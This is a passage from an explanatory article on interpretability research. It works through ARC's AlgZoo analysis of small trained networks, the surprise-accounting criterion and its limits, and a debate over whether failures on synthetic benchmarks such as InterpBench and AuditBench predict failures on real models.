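The network scores the first position as h₁ − h₂ and the second as h₂ − h₁. For the numbers 3 and 5, h is (2, 0) and the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

The trained network has the same pattern of signs, but its weights are uneven. When x is positive, its neurons end up as

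h₁ = ReLU(y − px) and h₂ = ReLU(qx − y)

after some harmless rescaling, where p is at most 1 and q is at least 1. The second position's lead over the first is Bh₂ − Ah₁, where A and B are positive. This leaves three cases:

- If y is above qx, only h₁ is active and the network picks the first position. This is right, because y must be larger than x.
- If y is below px, only h₂ is active and the network picks the second position, which is also right.
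- If y is in between, both are active and the lead is (Ap + Bq)x − (A + B)y. The network is always right here only if the two coefficients are equal.

Training made the coefficients equal to within about one part in 2,048. So the network switches its answer not exactly at y = x but along a line whose slope differs from 1 by about 1/2,048, and it is wrong between the two lines. The angle between them is about half of 1/2,048 radians. Negative values of x add another wedge of the same size, which brings the total to 1/2,048. The inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution, so every direction in the plane is equally likely, and the error rate should be

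(1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

*AlgZoo* reports a measured error rate very close to the calculated one. The calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

ARC's stricter test, surprise accounting, measures how much luck the explanation leaves unexplained. Each yes-or-no fact read off the weights adds one bit. Checking the signs of the ten weights, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1, adds 14 bits. Comparing coefficients in the cases where only one neuron is active adds another 4. Two matches to one part in 2,048 add 11 bits each, bringing the total to about 40. ARC counts a network as fully understood if this total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network. ARC judges that 40 is plausibly low enough, though it has no exact figure for the training.

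#### Where the method stops

Going through the cases one by one works because there are so few, but their number grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. For the 32-parameter network, which reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time, ARC used approximate symmetries to combine cases and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found that one neuron approximately holds the largest number up to two steps ago, and that others help compute the maximum with one number left out. When the number left out is the largest, that maximum is the second largest number. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand, with 22 neurons, that is right 99% of the time. But ARC could explain only five of the trained network's 16 neurons in this way. It also could not explain how the errors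 in its approximations add up, so it could not calculate the trained network's accuracy.

Readers of *AlgZoo* have tried too. In the comments, one described the activity of four neurons with an R² of 0.992, using the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another described how the network stores positions along a spiral. Someone replied to ask whether this could become an estimate of the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. An R² of 0.992 would be an excellent result for a probe, but it was only a start toward such an estimate.

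ARC has made more progress on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) lists trained networks as a key remaining challenge and suggests that understanding them will probably require knowing how they were trained as well as their final weights.

A good estimate could also predict a network's accuracy without identifying what any of its states represents, and Hilton accepts that "interpretability" may not be the right word for ARC's approach. Someone who wants to know what a model believes would still need a way to work that out from the calculation.

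### Whether failures on easy cases are informative

Large networks may compute in ways that small or specially made ones do not. An InterpBench network runs one algorithm, while a language model runs many at once. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than behaviours that arise more gradually. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model. Even within AuditBench, tools that helped with some models made results worse on others.

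Researchers often reply that these cases are useful mainly for exposing methods that fail. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that cannot find the circuits in their networks will not give faithful results on the most advanced models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso likewise describe their benchmark as a lower bound. Hilton points out that language models can easily perform the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model fully should be able to understand these networks.

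That argument works only if the test case is easier in every way that matters to the method, which isn't always true. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained them until every swap worked. They think the small gradients may explain why some gradient-based methods did badly, and an ordinary network might not have this problem.

Small networks can also be harder to analyse. In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd ran a contest to predict the average activations of random networks from their weights. One entrant, jamesrahenry, found that formulas outperformed sampling up to about 24 layers when each layer had 64 neurons, and beyond 48 layers when each had 1,024, probably because random fluctuations average out better over many neurons. A method that depends on such averaging could fail on 16 neurons and still work on a wide network, although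 trained weights are not random and may average out less well.

A method's failure on a test is stronger evidence against it when the test differs from real use only in being easier. In the synthetic tests of SAEs, the features exist by construction, they are linear, and the SAE is set to find the right number of them. An SAE that still misses them might do better on a real network, but its defenders would have to explain why the features are easier to find there.
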